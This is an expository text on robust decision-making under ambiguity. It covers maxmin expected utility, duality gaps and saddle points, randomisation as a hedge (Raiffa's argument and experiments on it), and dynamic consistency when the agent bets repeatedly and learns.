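If the convexified problem has a saddle point, the original problem has one exactly when the original set contains a worst-case model of the convexified problem. When the original set contains such a model $P^*$, nature can choose it and hold the agent to $V(P^*)$, which is the lower value. Conversely, if $(a^*,P^*)$ is a saddle point of the original problem, $a^*$ does no worse under any mixture of models than under $P^*$, so the same pair is a saddle point of the convexified problem.

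| Possible chances of heads | Lower value | Upper value | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.0201 | none |
| 0.4, 0.48 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.0008 | none |
| 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | 0 | 0 | $h=0$, $p=0.5$ |
| 0.55 or 0.65 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | $h=0.1$, $p=0.55$ |
| strictly between 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | none |

For this bet, nature's best choice is the available coin closest to fair. A list of coins leaves a gap if it has coins on both sides of 0.5 but no fair coin, and the gap is small if some coin on the list is nearly fair.

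### A worst case that no model attains

The last row of the table has no gap but still has no saddle point because, as with the urn whose share of red had to exceed 0.6, nature can always pick a lower $p$. The coin with $p=0.551$ limits the agent to at most 0.0052, and coins nearer to 0.55 bring that limit arbitrarily close to 0.0050 without reaching it. The agent's problem has a solution, a stake of 0.1, but that stake is the best reply only to $p=0.55$, which the set excludes.

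In practice this failure hardly affects the investor. Someone who takes $p=0.551$ as the worst model stakes 0.102 instead of 0.1, which lowers guaranteed utility by about two millionths. Adding the missing end point restores the saddle point, and because expected utility is continuous in $p$, it leaves the worst-case expected utility of every stake unchanged.

A set of models that is not closed causes trouble when the agent compares acts that tie at a missing boundary point. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare a sure payment of 0.4 with a bet that pays 1 if a certain event happens. The chance of the event is strictly above 0.4 and at most 0.75. The bet has the higher expected utility under every model in the set, but the greatest lower bound of expected utility is 0.4 for both acts, so the maxmin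 rule is indifferent between them. If the set were closed and the bet were still better under every model, the bet's minimum expected utility would be attained and would exceed 0.4.

### Naming the larger integer

Compactness can also fail because the models put their probability on ever larger states, and then there may be no missing limit point to add. An example is the game of naming the larger whole number. In the version that Wald described in 1945, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and equal numbers tie. To treat this as a decision under ambiguity, let nature's number be the unknown state and suppose the agent rules out no distribution over it. The set of models is then convex, but the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1, so the gap is the whole range of the payoffs.

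Randomising does not help the agent. Suppose the agent names 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. Nature answers with 11. The agent names 11 or more with probability less than one in a thousand, so its expected payoff is about −0.9985. Nature can do the same against any other distribution over the whole numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so nearly all of the probability lies below some finite number.

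If the numbers are capped, both players name the largest one allowed and tie. The value is 0 for every cap, so you can't tell from the values of the capped games that the uncapped game has no value.

Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Some game theorists require this only for finitely many events. A player may then give probability 0 to each number and probability 1 to all of them together. This strategy beats any particular number with certainty.

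When both players do this, though, the expected payoff depends on the order of averaging. If we average over the agent's number first, with nature's number held fixed, the agent always wins, and in the opposite order nature always wins. Capraro (2011), in *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies*, finds this odd for a symmetric game and restricts the permitted strategies to make the game fair.

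*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. In Wald's game, however, these equilibria can give the agent any payoff from −1 to 1. Keeping only the limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game leaves three payoffs, −1, 0 and 1, depending on which player can name the larger numbers. Neither set of equilibria gives the single number a maxmin agent needs to rank an action.

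### Payoffs that jump, and payoffs that are not concave

The max-min and min-max values can differ even when the set of models is compact and convex, if the payoff jumps in the wrong direction. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed this in 1957 with a game played on two battlefields. The agent sends a share $x$ of one unit of troops to the first field and the rest to the second. Nature sends $y$ and $1-y$, and has an extra half unit stationed in the second field. The agent's payoff is −1 if nature wins both fields, which happens when $x<y<x+\tfrac12$. It is 0 if $y=x$ or $y=x+\tfrac12$, and 1 otherwise.

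When both sides can randomise, the agent can guarantee $\tfrac13$ by choosing $x=0$ with probability $\tfrac13$ and $x=1$ with probability $\tfrac23$. No other mixture guarantees more. If the agent puts at most a third of the probability below one half, nature chooses $y=1$. If the agent puts more than a third there, nature chooses a $y$ just under one half, close enough that more than a third of the agent's probability still lies below $y$. Either way, the agent expects at most $\tfrac13$. When nature moves first, the lowest value it can hold the agent to is $\tfrac37$, by choosing $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 with probabilities $\tfrac17$, $\tfrac27$ and $\tfrac47$. The gap between the two values is about 0.095.

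Both sides want to be just under one half, and the game does not determine who can get closer. Khan and colleagues replace the interval with fine grids. If both sides have the same grid, the value is 0.4. If nature's grid gets closer to one half from below than the other side's does, the value is $\tfrac13$. They conclude that a game on a continuum is incomplete until the modeler says which large finite games it represents. An investor with continuous utility and bounded wealth does not have this problem, because a small change in the stake changes wealth only slightly.

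A utility function with a target has a jump and is not concave. Suppose the coin bettor has utility 1 if final wealth reaches 2 and 0 otherwise. Stakes are divisible, but the bettor can reach the target only by staking everything on one side. With $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the problem reduces to the earlier one of naming a colour from an urn, with a lower value of 0.4 and an upper value of 0.5.

Non-concave utilities don't always produce a gap between the max-min and min-max values. *Minimax identity with robust utility functional for a non-concave utility* (2022) notes that Sion's theorem does not apply to them and proves that the two values are equal by another method. The proof assumes that the probability space is *atomless*, meaning that any event can be divided into parts of any smaller probability. A single coin toss does not satisfy this assumption, because neither of its two outcomes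 can be divided.

### Intervals of parameters that curve

Investors usually let a parameter range over an interval rather than list values such as 0.4 and 0.6. The minimax theorems require a convex set of probability distributions, but when probabilities depend non-linearly on the parameter, an interval can produce a curved set that is not convex.

Two draws with replacement from the unknown urn gave such a set. If $p$ is the share of red balls, the chances of two reds, one ball of each colour, and two blacks are $p^2$, $2p(1-p)$ and $(1-p)^2$. Each model of these three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one outcome. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the model moves from the "two blacks" corner to the "two reds" corner along an arc that bends towards the third corner and gets halfway there at $p=0.5$. Convexification adds the region between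 the arc and the straight side that joins its ends.

Now a log investor with wealth 1 must divide all of it among three tickets, one for each outcome, each returning three times the money staked on it. An equal split returns 1 whatever happens, for a utility of 0, and it is the best split if the three outcomes are equally likely. No single urn makes them equally likely, but a mixture does, with weight two thirds on the urn with equal numbers of red and black and one sixth on each of the all-red and all-black urns. The equal split and this mixture form a saddle point of the convexified problem, so the lower value is 0 in both problems.

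If nature must name a single $p$, its best choice is 0.5. The investor then puts half the wealth on "one of each" and a quarter on each of the others, and ends with 1.5 if the colours differ and 0.75 if they match. The expected utility is $\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.75\approx0.0589$. This is the upper value, and it exceeds the lower value even though $p$ ranges over an unbroken interval.

The curvature matters only if the payoffs distinguish enough outcomes. If the investor could bet only on whether the colours match, expected utility would depend on the model only through the chance of a match. That chance takes every value from 0.5 to 1 as $p$ varies, so the investor would face a coin bet with an interval of probabilities, and there would be no gap. Curvature also does no harm when the worst-case model lies on the curve, as often happens when only an asset's average return is in doubt.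 A gap is more likely when volatility is unknown, and in some decisions taken in stages.

Whether the added mixtures are reasonable hypotheses is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example with two models that both treat events $X$ and $Y$ as independent, one giving each event probability $\tfrac13$ and the other $\tfrac23$. Their average gives $X$ and $Y$ together a probability of $\tfrac5{18}$, but independence would require $\tfrac14$. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a set of beliefs should be convex because the weighted averages of two rival models are possible ways of settling the conflict between them. The encyclopedia's *Historical appendix* objects that such a settlement may give up an independence that both rivals accept.

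For a maxmin agent, the dispute affects only how to describe the worst-case model. An agent who is sure that the urn has one fixed composition can interpret the mixture of three urns as a prior over compositions. Under that prior, the first draw gives information about the second.

### What a gap means for the agent

A duality gap measures how much more the agent could guarantee by learning the true model before choosing. In the two-machine bet, the gap is 0.0201 in log utility, equivalent to a sure gain of about 2 per cent of wealth. The gap does not weaken the guarantee itself, since the investor still gets at least 0 by staking nothing, whichever machine made the coin. With the coins 0.55 and 0.65 there is a saddle point, so learning the true model first would not raise the guarantee.

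Without a saddle point, the agent can no longer treat the robust problem as an ordinary problem with one model from the set. No model in the set is both the worst for the robust action and one under which that action is best, since that action and model would form a saddle point. In the two-machine bet, staying out is not the best choice under either coin, but it is the best choice for someone who thinks the two machines equally likely, because for a single toss that belief amounts to $p=0.5$.

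Dual methods, which look for the worst model first and then optimise against it, therefore give the upper value, 0.0201 for the coin and 0.0589 for the tickets, when the true guarantee is 0 in both cases. The resulting action can also be much worse than the robust one. Optimising against $p=0.6$ gives a stake of 0.2 on heads, with an expected utility of −0.0610 if the coin is the other one. Optimising against the half-red urn leaves the ticket buyer with wealth of 0.75 for certain if all the balls are the same colour.

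Running the dual method on the convexified set fixes this, because there the worst model for the coin is $p=0.5$ and the method returns 0. *Robust utility maximization for diffusion market model with misspecified coefficients* (Tevzadze and Toronjadze, 2009) does this for an investor who knows neither the average return nor the volatility of an asset. The paper lets nature mix parameter values, which produces a saddle point without changing the max-min.

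Convexifying the set of models does not close a gap that comes from indivisible actions. Schervish and colleagues give an example with two states and three acts. One act pays 1 only in the first state, another pays 1 only in the second, and the third pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The maxmin rule selects the sure 0.4, because each bet guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.25. But under every model at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more, so the sure payment is never the best act. Levi's rule of E-admissibility permits only actions that are best under at least one model in the set, so it excludes the sure payment. At a saddle point the two rules cannot conflict in this way, because the robust action is a best reply to a model in the set. When there is a gap, an agent may have to choose between the action with the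 highest guarantee and an action that is best under some model.

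## Can tossing a coin create a saddle point?

The agent in the urn bet has to name one colour. Tossing a coin to pick the colour can make the bet safer, which no change to the set of models can do.

### The urn bet with a coin

In the wholly unknown urn the share of red, $p$, can be anything from 0 to 1, and a correct bet has utility 1. An agent who bets on red with probability $q$, and on black otherwise, has expected utility

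$$U(q,p)=qp+(1-q)(1-p)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2q-1)(2p-1).$$

With a fair coin, $q=\tfrac12$ and the last term is zero whatever the urn contains, so the agent's guarantee rises from 0 to $\tfrac12$. The upper value was already $\tfrac12$, so the duality gap closes. At $p=q=\tfrac12$, neither nature changing $p$ alone nor the agent changing $q$ alone affects the payoff, so the fair coin and the half-red urn form a saddle point.

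Betting on red, betting on black and tossing any biased coin are also best replies to $p=\tfrac12$. None of these is robust, because a coin that picks red with probability $q$ guarantees only the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$.

To find the robust coin, the agent chooses the odds that make expected utility independent of the urn's composition. Suppose a correct bet on black has utility 2 and a correct bet on red still has utility 1. If the agent bets on red with probability $q$ and the urn's proportion of red is $p$, expected utility is $qp+2(1-q)(1-p)$. This does not depend on $p$ when $q=2(1-q)$, so the agent bets on red with probability $\tfrac23$ and guarantees an expected utility of $\tfrac23$. The worst-case urn is now two-thirds red, because the two bets then have equal expected utility.

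Tossing a coin does not help when one action is best under every model. For example, if the share of red lies between 0.6 and 0.9, betting on red guarantees at least a 0.6 chance of winning, and betting on black with any positive probability lowers that guarantee.

### Mixing by the agent and mixing by nature

Letting the agent toss a coin to choose between actions can raise the lower value but does not change the upper value. An agent who knows the model gains nothing from the coin, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of the actions in it. Convexification, which lets nature mix models, can instead lower the upper value but does not change the lower value.

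If the share of red is either 0.4 or 0.6, with nothing in between, the urn bet needs both:

| Who may mix | Lower value | Upper value | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| the agent | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nature | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

With finitely many actions and states and a closed set of models, a saddle point always exists when both sides can mix. With infinitely many actions and states, there may be none, as in the earlier game of naming the larger integer.

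Tossing a coin also creates a saddle point in the example where the maxmin agent took a sure 0.4 although it was not the best act under any model. The probability of the first state lay between 0.25 and 0.75, and one bet paid 1 in the first state while the other paid 1 in the second. Choosing between the bets with a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 0.5 under every model, which is more than 0.4, and is a best reply to the model that makes the states equally likely.

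Adding mixtures of models is a purely mathematical step, and the agent need not believe that the model is chosen at random. The same step, applied to volatilities, becomes important when prices move continuously. Tossing a coin, however, is a new action for the agent. It requires a device with known odds, and the agent has to abide by the result.

### Divisible stakes and Jensen's inequality

Investors seldom need the coin. Suppose an investor with wealth $w$ and concave utility $u$ draws the stake $h$ at random, with average $\bar h$. If outcome $\omega$ returns a gain of $r(\omega)$ per unit staked, Jensen's inequality gives

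$$u\big(w+\bar h\,r(\omega)\big)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_h\Big[u\big(w+h\,r(\omega)\big)\Big]\qquad\text{for every outcome }\omega .$$

The inequality still holds after averaging over the outcomes under any model $P$, so staking $\bar h$ for certain is at least as good as the random stake under every model. Its guarantee is therefore at least as high.

The log investor has wealth 1 and bets at even odds on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Staking 0.2 on heads guarantees an expected utility of only −0.0610. If the investor tosses a second, fair coin to decide whether the 0.2 goes on heads or tails, expected utility is $\tfrac12\ln1.2+\tfrac12\ln0.8\approx-0.0204$ under every model. The toss removes the ambiguity but not the risk. The average of the two bets is to stake nothing, which removes both and guarantees 0.

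The urn bet looks different because the agent cannot divide it. An agent with square-root utility who could bet half the money on each colour, and so collect half the prize for certain, would get a utility of 0.71, compared with 0.5 from the coin toss.

The argument fails when the average stake is not available or when utility is not concave. An investor who must stake exactly 0.2 on either heads or tails gains from the toss. So does the risk-lover with utility $w^2$, who could guarantee only 1.6 without it, against an upper value of 2. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to stake everything on heads or on tails gives an expected utility of 2 under every model, which closes the gap. The same strategy raises the guaranteed value for the bettor who needs to double the money from 0.4 to 0.5.

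However, randomising does not help the investor if the gap arises because the set of models does not include mixtures of its models. When the chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the log investor's gap of 0.0201 remains however the investor randomises. It closes only if nature can randomise between the two models.

### Raiffa's argument

Howard Raiffa used a coin toss in 1961 to argue against the choices Ellsberg had reported. Someone who prefers the known urn can toss a fair coin and bet on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the chance of having bet on it was one half. The known urn offers no better chance, so nobody should pay extra to bet on it.

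The maxmin rule agrees with Raiffa about the value of the coin. His argument is a problem only for someone who is free to toss a coin and still pays for the known urn. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2024) cites a more general result, which rests on a theorem of Wald. If an agent can randomise over the available options and commit to the outcome, then any choice that fits the usual models of ambiguity aversion is also consistent with expected utility under a single model. For maxmin agents, this follows from the saddle point, as it did for the coin bettor who looked like a Bayesian.

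The argument mostly does not apply to Ellsberg's own questions, because each of them fixed the colour. A coin toss between the two urns guarantees only $\tfrac14$, less than the known urn's $\tfrac12$, because half the time the agent ends up betting on the unknown urn, where the worst case is 0.

### Before or after the draw

The value of the coin depends on whether the model can respond to the toss. Let $\rho(a)$ be the probability with which the agent's device selects action $a$. If nature fixes the model before the toss, or at least without seeing the result, the mixture guarantees

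$$\min_{P\in C}\sum_a\rho(a)\,U(a,P).$$

If the model can depend on the result, the guarantee is

$$\sum_a\rho(a)\min_{P\in C}U(a,P),$$

which is an average of the guarantees of the separate actions and so never exceeds the best of them. In the urn bet the formulas give $\tfrac12$ and 0.

In the second formula, the urn's contents can depend on the coin toss. A real urn does not work that way, but nature here only represents the agent's caution. Once the coin lands heads, the agent holds a bet on red in an unknown urn, and an agent who re-evaluates that bet by its worst case values it at 0. The disagreement is about whether to evaluate the plan as a whole or the bets it leads to.

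The axioms behind the maxmin formula do not settle this because of the order of events they assume. Gilboa and Schmeidler used the framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which the state comes first and the act's lottery second. A half-and-half mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black is therefore a coin tossed after the ball is drawn, when there is no ambiguity left for nature to exploit. The axiom of uncertainty aversion is about mixtures of this kind, whereas Raiffa's coin is tossed before the draw.

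Anscombe and Aumann also allowed lotteries that come before the state, and their *reversal of order* axiom makes the agent indifferent between the two timings. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, drops this axiom. He compares Raiffa's coin toss between red and black with a coin toss between winning for certain and losing for certain. Whichever colour is drawn, both gambles give an even chance of the prize, so an agent who compares them colour by colour finds no difference. But an agent who looks at what each toss leads to finds two ambiguous bets in Raiffa's gamble and two sure outcomes in the other. Reversal of order allows only the colour-by-colour comparison.

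For an agent with one model, it makes no difference whether the coin or the ball comes first, because averaging over them in either order gives the same result. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) make this point in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* and add that under ambiguity aversion the Anscombe-Aumann order excludes plausible patterns of choice. Their own framework reverses the order.

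### A partial hedge

There is a good deal of room between a coin that removes all the ambiguity and a coin that removes none. Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, measures where an agent stands with a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. People can randomise in their heads, where nobody sees it, so he starts from preferences over sets of available acts. Let $J(f)$ be the maxmin value of an act $f$. Under his axioms, the agent values a set $A$ of acts at

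$$\max_{\rho}\Big[\delta\,J\Big(\sum_{f\in A}\rho(f)f\Big)+(1-\delta)\sum_{f\in A}\rho(f)J(f)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the ways of randomising among the acts in $A$. The term with weight $\delta$ is the value of the mixture when the randomisation hedges, and the other term is its value when it does not. Raiffa's argument assumes $\delta=1$.

Suppose the share of red lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A bet on either colour guarantees a winning probability of 0.2, while a bet on the known urn wins with probability 0.5. If the experimenter fixes the colour, the agent would give up 0.3 of winning probability to bet on the known urn. If the agent may choose the colour, a fair coin is worth $0.5\delta+0.2(1-\delta)$, and this premium falls to $0.3(1-\delta)$. Saito proves that, for an agent with no favourite colour, the premium is $(1-\delta)|C|/2$, where $|C|$ is the width of the interval of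 shares. The premium is also the part of the duality gap that the coin does not close.

An experimenter who lets people choose the colour therefore can't infer the set of models from the premium. An agent with shares from 0.2 to 0.8 and $\delta=\tfrac12$ pays a premium of 0.15, and so does an agent with shares from 0.35 to 0.65 who does not regard a coin toss as a hedge. Also having each of them bet on a fixed colour would distinguish them, because $\delta$ does not affect the premium for that bet.

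Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, give the partial hedge a story about timing. The agent believes that nature has already chosen a *scenario*, which is itself a set of models, and will choose a model from that scenario after the agent moves. Let $\mathbb M$ be the collection of possible scenarios. The value of a lottery that selects act $f$ with probability $\rho(f)$ is

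$$\min_{M\in\mathbb M}\ \sum_f\rho(f)\,\min_{P\in M}\int u(f)\,dP .$$

A coin protects the agent from not knowing the scenario, but not from ambiguity within it, because only the minimum over scenarios is taken after averaging over the toss. Suppose the scenarios are all the intervals of width 0.3 between 0.2 and 0.8, each giving a range for the probability of red. In the scenario $[l, l+0.3]$, a bet on red guarantees $l$ and a bet on black guarantees $0.7-l$, so a fair coin is worth 0.35 in every scenario. This agent is Saito's with $\delta=\tfrac12$, and Saito's formula is a special case of Ke and Zhang's.

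One can also put the whole dispute in terms of the set of models, provided that a model covers the toss as well as the ball. Let $p_H$ be the share of red if the coin lands heads, when the agent bets on red, and $p_T$ the share if it lands tails, when the agent bets on black. The agent wins with probability

$$\tfrac12p_H+\tfrac12(1-p_T)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(p_T-p_H),$$

so the guarantee depends only on how far apart nature may set the two shares. With both between 0.2 and 0.8:

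| What the model may do after the toss | Guarantee of the coin |
|---|---|
| keep the same share for heads and tails | 0.5 |
| differ by up to 0.3 between heads and tails | 0.35 |
| take any two shares | 0.2 |

The gap in the lower two rows arises because the agent has no randomising device whose outcome nature cannot respond to. It does not arise from a non-convex set of models, since the set of pairs is convex in each row.

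### Keeping to the result

An agent who sees the coin as a complete hedge may still be unable to use it. Suppose again that the two bets guarantee 0.25 each and the sure payment is 0.4. Before the toss, the coin is worth 0.5 to the agent, more than the sure payment. If it lands heads, the agent holds the bet on the first state, which guarantees only 0.25, and wants to switch to the sure 0.4 if it is still on offer. Kuzmics and colleagues describe an agent who tosses repeatedly and may end up with the known bet after all.

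So a saddle point that depends on randomising also requires the decision-maker to be committed to the result, either because someone else carries it out or because the other options are no longer available. Randomised policies in sequential problems require this commitment at every date.

### A coin that makes things worse

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, develop a theory in which mixing beforehand never helps and can do harm. They begin with someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing. A bet on the temperature in Athens requires this person to think about one unfamiliar city. Tossing a coin between that bet and a similar one on Beijing requires thinking about both, and still leaves the person with an ambiguous bet. So it seems natural to prefer either bet to the coin toss.

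In their model the agent can narrow down the set of models by an effort such as contemplation. Narrower sets cost more. The agent values a lottery over acts at

$$\max_{M\in\mathbb M}\Big[\sum_f\rho(f)\min_{P\in M}\int u(f)\,dP-c(M)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb M$ now contains the sets of models that the agent can adopt and $c(M)$ is the cost of adopting $M$. The agent has to choose one set for the whole lottery, and a set that suits one act may not suit another.

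In their numerical example there are two states, and the agent can adopt, at no cost, any interval of width $\tfrac12$ for the probability of the first state. The best interval runs from $\tfrac12$ to 1 for a bet on the first state and from 0 to $\tfrac12$ for a bet on the second, and each guarantees $\tfrac12$. If a fair coin decides between the two bets, the agent must use a single interval for both. With an interval from $l$ to $l+\tfrac12$, the coin is worth $\tfrac12l+\tfrac12(\tfrac12-l)=\tfrac14$ whatever $l$ is, which is half the value of either bet. Yet this agent ranks all plain acts as someone certain that the states are equally likely would, so only choices that involve a prior toss would distinguish the two.

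The formula takes a maximum over sets where Ke and Zhang's takes a minimum. A maximum of averages is never above the average of the maximums, so a mixture of two lotteries cannot be better than the better of the two, although it can be with a minimum. Akita and Nakamura's agent therefore never tosses a coin and then regrets the result in the way just described, because the agent would not choose a lottery over two acts when a better act was available.

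The model gives a reason to doubt that randomising is harmless, but it applies less directly to the urn. Red and black in one urn depend on the same unknown, so tossing a coin to choose between them adds no unfamiliar event. Akita and Nakamura accept that the special role of prior mixing in their theory does not apply to the two-colour experiment, and they leave it to future experiments to show where the model fits.

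### Do people use the hedge?

Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's coin with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2018 and 2020. Box A held 49 white and 51 red balls. Box B held 100 balls, each green or yellow, in proportions the experimenters did not reveal. Each participant placed one bet, on white, green or yellow, and won 10 dollars if the colour was right. In half the design, participants could also choose to let a coin decide their bet. The student acting as monitor would toss the coin after drawing the balls, and the experimenters would set the bet to green on heads and yellow on tails.

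Without the coin, this game has a lower value of 0.49, from betting on white, and an upper value of 0.5. Tossing the coin closes this gap. It wins half the time whichever ball comes out of Box B, so a bet on white is worse in every case, and no maxmin agent who understands the offer should bet on white.

Some groups also watched short videos before choosing. One video went through Raiffa's argument ball by ball to arrive at a 50 per cent chance for either colour. The other went through the same gamble toss by toss, showing that the chance of winning was still unknown after either heads or tails. Neither recommended a choice. When no coin was offered, the videos described an imaginary one that participants could toss in their heads. In all, 389 students took part, and the results include 364 choices.

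| Videos shown | White, no coin on offer | White, coin on offer | Coin, when on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| the opposing argument | not run | 41% | 41% |
| both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, only about a quarter of participants hedged by taking the coin, and more than a third chose the bet that the coin beats. Two thirds took the coin after seeing the video of Raiffa's argument, and more than half did so when they also saw the opposing video. Because the videos added no facts about the payoffs, Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many participants had not understood the problem from a complete description alone.

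When participants had to supply the coin themselves, 58 per cent bet on white after watching both videos. An imaginary toss would have given them the same hedge if they had trusted it and kept to it. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that people would, on reflection, want a way to commit to a random choice. The difference between 58 and 23 per cent is large for groups of 60 and 56 people, but the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. The rise from 45 to 58 per cent is weaker evidence, because chance could easily produce it. The stakes were also small, since choosing the coin over white added an average of 10 cents to the expected winnings from a 10-dollar prize.

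All the theories have difficulty explaining the 23 per cent who still bet on white when the coin was available. The experimenters had told everyone that the toss would follow the draw, and a toss after the draw is a full hedge for both Saito's agent and Ke and Zhang's, however they value a toss before it.

Earlier experiments that offered the coin without commentary found even less interest in it, and most participants did not care whether the toss came before or after the draw. Saito's working paper cites data from Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler that vary more from person to person. Of the 14 people who were indifferent to mixing after the draw, 12 were also indifferent to mixing before it. The 35 who liked mixing after the draw had differing views on mixing before it, and some disliked it.

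An experiment's payment rule can also act as a coin toss. Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one picked at random. Suppose someone chooses the unknown urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. If the two questions are equally likely to count, this person has Raiffa's hedge without tossing a coin. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people treat the payment rule this way. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices into a single problem, and the other half treated each question separately. Paying for one random question can therefore make some maxmin agents appear not to be averse to ambiguity.

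## What changes when the agent decides repeatedly and can learn?

For a single toss, mixing a coin whose chance of heads is 0.4 with one whose chance is 0.6 has the same effect as adding every coin in between. This is no longer true over several tosses, because the agent can learn from the early results which of the two coins is likelier. There are then several ways to enlarge the set of models, and the resulting saddle points can have different values.

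### Two tosses of one coin

An investor with wealth 1 and logarithmic utility bets at even odds on two tosses of the same coin. The chance of heads is either 0.4 on both tosses or 0.6 on both. A plan consists of a stake for the first toss, a stake for the second toss if the first lands heads, and another if it lands tails, each as a share of current wealth. Because utility is logarithmic, the expected utility of a plan is the sum of the expected utilities of its two bets.

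The robust plan stakes nothing on the first toss and then 0.04 on whichever side came up. It amounts to a bet that the two tosses match. They match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 0.52 for either coin, so under both models the plan's expected utility is

$$0.52\ln1.04+0.48\ln0.96\approx0.0008 .$$

No plan guarantees more than the robust plan. If the two coins are equally likely, the first toss is fair and the best stake on it is 0. After heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.6 coin from 0.5 to 0.6, so the chance of a second head is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$ and the best stake is 0.04 on heads. After tails, it is 0.04 on tails. These are the robust plan's stakes, so the robust plan is the best reply to the even mixture. Any other plan averages less than 0.0008 over the two coins, and it guarantees less than that too, because a plan's worst case cannot exceed its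 average.

If nature moves first, it must choose one coin. An agent who knows the coin stakes 0.2 on its likelier side both times, so the upper value is $2\times0.0201\approx0.0403$. Convexification lets nature choose the even mixture. This lowers the upper value to 0.0008, and the robust plan forms a saddle point with the even mixture.

### Choosing the coin afresh

Now let nature pick any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 at each toss, and let its second choice depend on the first result. The models now include a coin that is fair at both tosses, and no plan has positive expected utility under that model. A saddle point still exists, but its value is 0 and the agent never bets.

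| Models of the two tosses | Lower value | Upper value | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout or 0.6 throughout | 0.0008 | 0.0403 | none |
| all mixtures of those two coins | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | bet 0.04 on a match, even mixture |
| any one chance from 0.4 to 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0 | never bet, 0.5 throughout |
| 0.4 or 0.6, chosen afresh at each toss | 0 | 0.0403 | none |
| any chance from 0.4 to 0.6, chosen afresh | 0 | 0 | never bet, 0.5 at each toss |

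The second and last rows both enlarge the set in the first row and close its duality gap, but only the mixtures leave the agent's guarantee unchanged. In the third row, filling in the interval of coins is no longer the same as convexifying. Two tosses of a fair coin match only half the time, so the bet on a match loses 0.0008 on average, and adding this one coin removes all the profit from learning.

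The small difference between 0.0008 and 0 grows with the number of tosses. After $n$ tosses, someone who bets according to the even mixture has wealth equal to $2^n$ times the mixture's probability of the sequence that occurred, while someone who knows the coin has $2^n$ times that coin's probability of the sequence. The mixture's probability is at least half the true coin's, so the first bettor's log wealth never trails by more than $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Over 100 tosses, the informed bettor has an expected log wealth of 2.01, and the uninformed one can guarantee an expected log wealth of at least 1.32, which is equivalent to multiplying wealth by 3.7 for certain. If nature chooses the coin afresh at each toss, the agent can still guarantee only 0 and never bets.

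### The plan that the agent abandons

Suppose the agent adopts the robust plan for the two coins and the first toss comes up heads. Conditioning each model on this result leaves the chance of heads on the second toss at 0.4 or 0.6. If the agent solves the maxmin problem again with these two models, it faces the single bet on a coin from one of two machines, and stakes 0. The planned stake of 0.04 on heads now has a worst-case expected utility of −0.0088. After tails, the agent likewise drops the planned bet on tails.

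So the agent gives up the plan whatever happens. An agent who foresees this can count on only 0 from the two tosses, and would pay up to about 0.08 per cent of wealth to be able to commit to the plan.

Before the first toss, the worst case had to be one coin, or one mixture of coins, for both results. The 0.6 coin makes the planned bet bad after tails but good after heads. After the toss, the agent considers only the result that occurred, so the worst case is the 0.4 coin after heads and the 0.6 coin after tails. The chance of a match was 0.52 under both coins before the toss, but after either result it is 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the coin, an effect statisticians call *dilation*.

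Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, attribute the conflict to confusing two games, one in which an opponent chooses the model before anyone sees the data and one in which the opponent chooses afterwards. The robust plan is right in the first game and remains right after the data arrive, while the second game calls for updating every model and solving again. Information can hurt the agent in the second game, because the opponent also sees it and may make better use of it.

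One of their examples has a much larger conflict than the coin bet. An agent sees one bit and has to guess another. The visible bit is usually 0 under one model and usually 1 under the other. In both models, the hidden bit is very probably 1 if the visible bit takes its usual value and very probably 0 otherwise. If both probabilities are 0.9, an agent who always guesses 1 is right with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ under either model. An agent who looks at the visible bit, updates and solves again finds that the hidden bit is 1 with probability 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other. The best guarantee this agent can then get is 0.5, by guessing at random.

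### Rectangular sets

*Dynamic consistency* rules out this kind of reversal. It requires that if two plans agree up to now, and one will be at least as good as the other whatever the agent learns next, then that plan is at least as good now. The coin bettor violates it by preferring, before the toss, a plan that looks worse after heads and after tails.

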